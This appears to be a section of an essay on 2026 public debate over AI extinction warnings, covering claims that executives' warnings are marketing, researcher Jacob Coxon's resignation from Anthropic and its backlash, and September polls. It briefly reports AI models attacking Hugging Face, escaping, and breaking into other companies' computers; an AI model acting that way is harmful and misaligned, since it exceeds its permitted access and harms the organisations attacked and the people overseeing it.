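The campaign group Fight for the Future takes almost exactly this position. Its *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) quotes the group's director, Evan Greer, as saying that people can't trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say" but should accept that the technology is dangerous. The group asks for strict regulation rather than self-regulation by the industry.

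Much of the public also seems to separate the warning from the person giving it. Slingshot Strategies read its respondents Musk's statement that AI is a greater danger than nuclear warheads and asked whether they trusted him to manage the risk. Most didn't, although the warning seemed right to many of them, and several pointed out that he was building the thing he warned about. In September, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted the leaders' claim that AI could destroy humanity. The poll can't show whether the leaders had convinced them, because by then people could also have been reacting to Hugging Face, or to what they had themselves seen AI do.

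### The charge that the warnings are marketing

The accusation returned in September 2026, when Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by The Intercept, asked whether this was more hype to draw in investment, but decided that speculating about the executives' motives was a waste of time. Her main complaint was that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing existing harms, and that it came just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give little support to the idea that such talk distracts individual readers, but the talk could still change what journalists and politicians focus on.

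Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, makes the fullest case that warnings about AI risk serve as marketing. In a Fortune commentary, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), he argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar stock market listings need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction. He was replying partly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who insisted when resigning from Anthropic that such fears were no marketing stunt. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement, "intentional or not".

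Serazio's claim is more careful than calling the executives liars, but it is also harder to test, because proof that they were sincere wouldn't count against it. Evidence that warnings don't sell AI could. The closest evidence is from Brodeur and colleagues, who found that reading about AI's environmental costs reduced people's stated plans to use AI, while reading about its benefits made them more willing to pay for a chatbot. But high electricity use doesn't make AI seem powerful in the way that a threat to humanity does, so Serazio could fairly answer that nobody has tested his claim.

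Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes a second way fear might benefit AI companies. If AI is dangerous, only a few companies can be trusted to build it safely. That is a good message for raising money, even if it alarms consumers. Amodei has argued that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong safeguards before less careful competitors do, and in February investors gave Anthropic $30 billion.

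Anthropic made that pitch almost literally in a television advertisement in July 2026, shown during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it begins with a burning house. A voice asks whether AI can be trusted, while the screen shows what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd. Another asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions", and Anthropic says that answering such questions is its job. The advertisement gives viewers no reason to think AI is dangerous and doesn't explain what Anthropic would do about it, so it is a clear case of presentation without argument. One widely shared post mocked the idea of raising the question of superintelligence by showing gravestones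 "for half a second".

Altman wrote that he had thought the film was satire. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that he had already accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in April, after Amodei repeated his warning of an employment crisis just as the company unveiled a model so powerful that only selected partners could use it. But Altman himself had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Fast Company pointed out that OpenAI released a security tool with restricted access soon after his April remark. He also competes with Anthropic for customers and investors, so his accusation, like the warnings, could serve his own company's interests.

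### What the warnings cost the companies

The usual reply is that such warnings would be a strange way to sell anything. A company that publicly says its product could kill everyone encourages lawmakers to restrict the product. It also becomes easier to sue, because if the product later hurts someone, the victim's lawyers can quote the chief executive to show that the company knew about the danger.

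There is some evidence that the warnings hurt the companies. Only 26% of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively. Several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election, and a consultant to executives said some leaders were genuinely worried. Lennard acknowledged that AI stocks had fallen during the September warnings. This suggests that investors did not take the warnings as good news, but share prices move for many reasons and a few days of trading are weak evidence.

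The reply is less convincing if the companies expect to shape the rules. A large company can afford tests and paperwork that would ruin a small competitor, and it can ask for regulation in general while opposing any rule that would hurt it. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, may be an example. Booth reports that its sponsor, Alex Bores, said that the version legislators passed would have forced OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. The final law makes companies report only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

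Bores is defending his own bill, and a company might have honest objections to a badly drafted rule. Still, an outsider can learn more about a company's priorities from its lobbying than from another alarming interview, because a company that believed its own warnings would presumably want its competitors to report their accidents. OpenAI revealed its part in the attack when no law required it to, which counts in its favour, although Hugging Face had already gone to the police.

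## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon had much less to sell than Altman or Amodei. He was 27 and almost unknown. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two days after the thread went up, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that it had passed 150 million views.

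### The thread and the replies

Coxon had spoken to the *Wall Street Journal* before posting his thread. The newspaper published its exclusive 18 minutes before the thread's first post, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's detailed blog post about the thread.

In the first post, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He warned of systems that could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He said executives chose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but admitted in private that they were afraid. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but kept going because they trusted nobody else to get there responsibly. He thought no private company should launch the final stage from its Slack, a workplace messaging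 program, and that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure the researchers were under, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but he did not call it fake. Forlini complained that Coxon had not said what people should do about the danger. That is a little unfair, because he had suggested a ban, but only governments or companies could carry one out, not most of his readers.

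Most of the thread is Coxon's testimony about what people inside the companies believe. He was well placed to give it but less well placed to show that those people are right, and he barely tries to in the thread. He lists powers that AI may gain without explaining why AI would use them against anyone.

His time at Anthropic was also short, with reports ranging from six weeks to four months. paddo writes that Coxon joined in July and stayed four months, but even if he started on 1 July, he would have been there for only ten weeks. Readers therefore had reason to question how well he knew the company.

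Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, largely settled that question. He wrote that Coxon was "correct here" and that people at Anthropic sincerely thought AI might wipe out humanity. He put the chance of this happening in the next ten years above 10%. He thought the company was doing its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Stanciuc dates this reply to the following day, but X's post IDs, which are based on the time of posting, place it about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post.

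The 10% figure came from Hubinger, not from Coxon's thread. It is a personal judgement, and running an alignment team doesn't give anyone a way to measure the chance of extinction. His admission that Anthropic has no plan got less attention than the figure, but it is better evidence because he would know if the company had one.

Other insiders backed Coxon. Anthropic researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution". Anthropic officially stated that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

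On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for limits on how fast AI systems gain new abilities. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct. The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

paddo thinks this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Amodei accepted the diagnosis and rejected the treatment. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also objected to companies making such decisions alone, and Amodei's plan still had Anthropic setting its own pace, with outside evaluators watching. The criticism is mostly right, though "changed nothing" goes too far if the companies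 keep the commitments they made that week. Amodei's answer also shows how little a listener can infer from hearing that two people agree about AI risk. He and Coxon agreed that the danger was real, and one of them resigned over it while the other went on running the company.

### Why this resignation spread

Researchers had resigned with warnings before. By paddo's figures, Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6 million views and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million, while Coxon's first post had 169 million by 13 September. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can account for several views, and many people who scrolled past Coxon's post will not have read it. It got one like for every 214 views. Even with a very generous allowance for repeat views and people who didn't read it, Coxon's post had a far larger audience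 than the other two.

Coxon's standing can't explain it. Leike had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, which made him a far more authoritative source on the subject than Coxon, who worked on pretraining. But Leike's language was milder. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which sounds like a dispute about office priorities, while Coxon told readers that the companies were gambling with their lives.

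The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that Coxon's resignation had more effect than earlier warnings because the audience had changed. He compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, because they held the interest of people who already cared and then faded. During 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed a similar escape by its own models at about the same time, and an OpenAI system produced a celebrated result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. People outside the industry began to think they should perhaps pay attention. Lambert writes that Coxon then "stumbled into this new powder keg" with a frightening story, the simplest and most gripping kind.

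This fits the sequence of events well. Sharma left Anthropic only seven months before Coxon, and most of the events Lambert lists happened in between. It also fits the two-route model, since people who have just seen AI do something alarming have more reason to listen to someone who says it will get worse.

paddo has a rival explanation, that the thread spread because "the building confirmed it". Earlier resignations had met with silence from colleagues, and this time the head of alignment agreed and attached a number. Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves start to voice it because others are doing so. The Center for AI Safety had hoped its list of signatures would have the same effect in 2023. Because Hubinger replied so quickly, his agreement could have driven much of the spread on the first night.

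The two explanations are compatible, and a single case can't show how much each contributed. It also helped that the *Journal* had given other newsrooms a respectable source to follow, and that Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Luck probably played a part too. In a 2006 experiment, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people download unfamiliar songs. They split some of the participants into eight groups and let them see what others in their own group had downloaded. A song that became a hit in one group could do poorly in another. Posts on X spread in much the same way, so advocates who copy Coxon's wording and timing can't count on reaching an audience like his.

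### The backlash

On 9 September, Coxon told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". AInauten's *Scoop*, which summarises the interview, says the shares were two months from vesting and calls his decision "a credibility signal". Giving up the equity rebutted the charge that his warning was marketing more effectively than anything an executive could say.

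He also began giving many interviews. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* said he had gone from obscurity to being a notable critic of AI "literally overnight". On 12 September he told Laura Kuenssberg of the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at property in the countryside. Asked for a timeline, he gave two years as the worst case, but also described a scenario with swarms of AI agents that could take six months to a year (SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026)). Opponents will be able to quote the shorter figure against him as early as March 2027, whatever qualifications he attached to it.

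Sceptics began looking into Coxon almost immediately. By 10 September, Bolt (2026) had written in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Others noticed that three AI policy accounts had shared the thread within 15 minutes.

The most detailed version of the charge in the first week came from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked for decades towards human-level AI and has long disputed predictions of doom. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, alleged that the resignation was part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy" by effective altruists. He described Coxon as a committed believer who joined the companies and then chose when to go public, with help from his network, rather than a programmer who became frightened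 by his own work.

Goertzel's evidence is mostly biographical. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of a foundation's filings, Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the main funder of effective altruist causes. Goertzel describes the exact figure as online gossip at this point. He also cites 80,000 Hours, which has advised people who want to do good to consider jobs at AI companies, but gives no evidence that Coxon took a job on its advice. Coxon told *Time* that he was inspired by Kokotajlo's group and hoped to do similar work.

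If this is accurate, Coxon was probably worried about AI before he worked on it, and he wants to be an advocate. That would weaken one inference people might draw from the story, that he saw something at work which changed his mind. It hardly affects his account of what his colleagues believed, because they confirmed it. Nor is it evidence of manipulation, since people with strong views about AI tend to seek out jobs and grants connected with it, and many of them know each other. Goertzel acknowledges that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

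Some people openly organise publicity about AI risk, as with the training for online creators that The Philadelphia Inquirer described in April. But that doesn't show who, if anyone, organised Coxon.

On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires published a more specific accusation. Its summary of the report, reposted on the conservative forum Free Republic (SmokingJoe, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*), says that Coxon had "insisted that he wasn't working with any third party organizations", but that sources familiar with the matter said a public relations firm called DEY. was booking his interviews. According to Pirate Wires, the firm represents many prominent people in AI safety. A source it describes as having direct knowledge also said that DEY. had booked Nate Soares of MIRI in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement.

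The summary relies on unnamed sources and quotes neither Coxon nor the firm. It also doesn't give the date of Coxon's denial or the question he was answering, both of which affect whether the denial was true. If he spoke on the first day and hired help a week later, he told the truth. The claim about Soares is more serious because it would mean the firm knew about the resignation before the public did, but Pirate Wires attributes it to a single source.

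A day later, Smith (2026) covered the story for RedState, another conservative site, in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*. The headline strengthens the accusation in two ways. It turns a denial of working with outside organisations into a denial of any outside help, and "receipts" suggests documents, whereas Pirate Wires had cited what people told it.

Two weeks before the Pirate Wires report, Lambert had considered whether the resignation was coordinated. He called it "opportunistic media coordination" and not a mass political campaign. He knew about the *Journal* exclusive and suspected that Coxon had told advocacy groups his plans that morning and asked them to spread the word. He considered this normal practice, not evidence of a conspiracy. He found it decisive that nobody involved, including Coxon, had expected the thread to spread so far.

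Lambert's opinion carries some weight because he disagrees with Coxon about the danger. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats seriously. He thinks AI will speed up AI research less than Coxon's colleagues expect, because people must still make many of the decisions and today's models lack intuition and creativity. He also says that many employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch and work with a "religious energy". Yet he was sure that Coxon was sincere and criticised people who were combing through his account for signs of a plot. If DEY. did book Soares in advance, there was more planning than Lambert guessed, but his main point would still hold, because sincere people also try to get their announcements noticed.

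### When a messenger's appeal is that nobody sent him

Even if everything in the Pirate Wires summary is true, Hubinger still agreed with Coxon, and Anthropic still lacked a plan. Whether a publicist arranged a television interview has no bearing on how safe AI is.

If Coxon denied having help while he was getting it, he misled people about something they could check, which is a reason to trust him less about private conversations they can't check. Listeners may also have thought that Coxon, Soares and Kokotajlo each decided independently to speak that week. If one firm or one circle of friends arranged some of those appearances, their timing is weaker evidence that the alarm was widespread.

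The discovery that Coxon had a publicist did him far more damage than it would have done to almost any other advocate in this field. Nobody is shocked that an advertising agency made MIRI's cinema film, and ControlAI's campaigners wear suits and tell legislators who employs them. A publicist is poor evidence of insincerity, because a person with more than 100 million views and reporters calling from several countries needs somebody to manage his diary. But Coxon had attracted sympathy as a young man who gave up money and wrote down what he thought, so people could easily take a publicist as proof that his sincerity was a performance.

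Coxon was credible because he had lost his shares and because he seemed to be acting alone. Hiring a publicist would not reduce his financial loss, but one news story could spoil the impression that he was alone. He could easily have protected himself by saying on the first day that he had given the *Journal* an interview and, if true, that a firm was handling his requests. Some people would have sneered, but reporters would have had nothing to reveal two weeks later. Advocates who want to use an insider's plain speech should probably assume that any help they give will become public, and disclose it first.

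No one knows how many people now think less of Coxon. Politico's pollsters found that 26% of Americans considered the AI leaders' warnings a marketing stunt, but they asked about company leaders, not Coxon, and finished nine days before the Pirate Wires report. The accusation probably damaged his reputation mostly among readers of the conservative sites that promoted it.

### What the September polls asked

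Several polls published in the three weeks after the thread found that most Americans are worried about AI, but their questions differed. The table covers CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, and the Politico and Quinnipiac polls. It also includes a survey that YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025, almost a year before the resignation.

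| Poll of Americans | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Whether AI will act on its own to harm people | Most are worried |
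| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | 2023 and 2026 | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | Liberals 42%, then 61%; conservatives 45%, then 44% |

SmarterArticles, a blog, compared the first two rows and concluded that belief in the danger "rose on cue" in September. The surveys had 1,770 and 2,064 respondents, so a rise from 53% to 63% would be far too large to be due to chance. But the surveys offered different answers, so comparing them doesn't show whether belief rose or fell. Politico's 63% consists of 17% who thought destruction almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance of extinction could reasonably call that a moderate risk, but would not call extinction likely. If only the top two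 answers in the Politico poll correspond to "likely", the comparable figure is 37%, which would be a fall of 16 points.

The October 2025 survey shows that the fear was widespread long before Coxon resigned. It also found that 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose slowly from 37% in 2021 to 52% by the middle of 2026.

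Measuring the thread's effect would require polls that asked the same question just before and just after 8 September. The closest available comparison is from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% said more harm, little changed from March, even though AI systems had broken into other companies' computers over the summer and the most widely seen warning yet had followed. But the question concerned only daily life, and a person can become much more afraid of extinction while still finding chatbots useful for everyday tasks.

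Even a perfectly timed pair of polls, one before the thread and one after, could not have separated its effect from that of the week's other news. Between the thread and the first day of Politico's survey, Amodei published his essay, the heads of the other leading companies endorsed it, Coxon appeared on the BBC and President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. An experimenter could now show the thread to some people and not to others, but many in the comparison group would already have heard about it.

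Wording had just as much influence on what people seemed to want done. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was good enough and that companies should pause development, while 31% wanted them to carry on. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause over carrying on would apparently be content with something milder. For MIRI and ControlAI, which want a ban on superintelligence, the 30% is probably the more realistic measure of firm support.

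When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Coxon and Hubinger warned mainly about the second danger.

The same poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet only about a quarter of Politico's respondents dismissed the leaders' warnings as marketing, and about half thought the leaders believed them. People can distrust executives' motives and still accept that their fear is real, particularly when a researcher who has just resigned says it is.

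SmarterArticles' larger complaint is that all this worry has produced no action. It cites a protest of about 300 people in London and a Gallup list of Americans' worries that did not include AI. But the protest took place in February and the Gallup survey in March, so neither can show what people did after the thread. Gallup also chose the 16 worries it asked about, so AI's absence from the list does not show whether Americans would have named it. In Congress, the timing makes it hard to credit Coxon for Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, which they formally unveiled on 23 September but had announced five days before he resigned.

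### Why liberals became more worried than conservatives

In 2023, YouGov found that 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals worried that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figure for liberals was 17 points higher than the figure for conservatives. Nearly all of the change came from liberals, since the figure for conservatives moved by only one point.

Politico's poll shows a smaller gap. According to Landymore, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump's, and the two groups were equally likely to think destruction almost certain. Much of the difference between the polls may arise because Politico compared voters rather than liberals and conservatives, and many people who vote for either party call themselves moderates. Neither poll shows that conservatives are unconcerned.

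One possible cause is the messengers, since people often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they already support. By 2026 the best-known politician calling for a ban was Sanders, a socialist, and conservative sites were describing Coxon's supporters as a network of wealthy liberal donors and activists. Trump said on 11 September that his concern was losing the race to build AI, blamed "very negative forces" two days later, and was soon calling fears of extinction a hoax. In Engagious's July focus groups, conservatives were unmoved by warnings from technology executives that liberals found fairly convincing, which also fits this explanation.

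The timing fits less well, because Trump's remarks came in mid-September 2026 and the rise among liberals was measured from 2023. His remarks can't explain most of a change that may have taken three years. Conservatives had also heard the warning from their own side. Steve Bannon signed the superintelligence statement in 2025, Glenn Beck interviewed Kokotajlo, and Ted Cruz, who had complained that regulating AI would help China, called Coxon's thread "scary as hell". If the messengers are responsible, they must have kept conservatives from becoming more worried during three years when the news gave everyone more reason to worry. A poll can't show what conservatives would otherwise have thought.

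Who is in government may matter as much as who gives the warning. In 2023, liberals could hope that a Democratic president would restrain the companies. They have less reason to expect that from Trump, whose administration wants to beat China to the most powerful AI, while conservatives have more reason to trust the government. A liberal could therefore become more worried without hearing a new argument or a new speaker.

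People may also judge a danger by its proposed remedy. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found that Republicans were more willing to accept a forecast of climate change after reading about a free-market solution than after reading about government regulation. The most discussed remedies for AI risk are bans and treaties, which conservatives might dislike whoever proposed them. In the Politico poll, the gap between the parties was four points wider on pausing development (58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters) than on the risk itself. This is consistent with conservatives disliking the remedy, but the difference is too small to rely on.

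If the messengers caused the gap, advocates need more people like Cruz and Bannon. If the proposed remedy caused it, sending Cruz to argue for Sanders's bill would achieve little, and advocates would do better to ask conservatives for measures they already like, such as the export controls and emergency shutdown powers that Engagious's participants supported.
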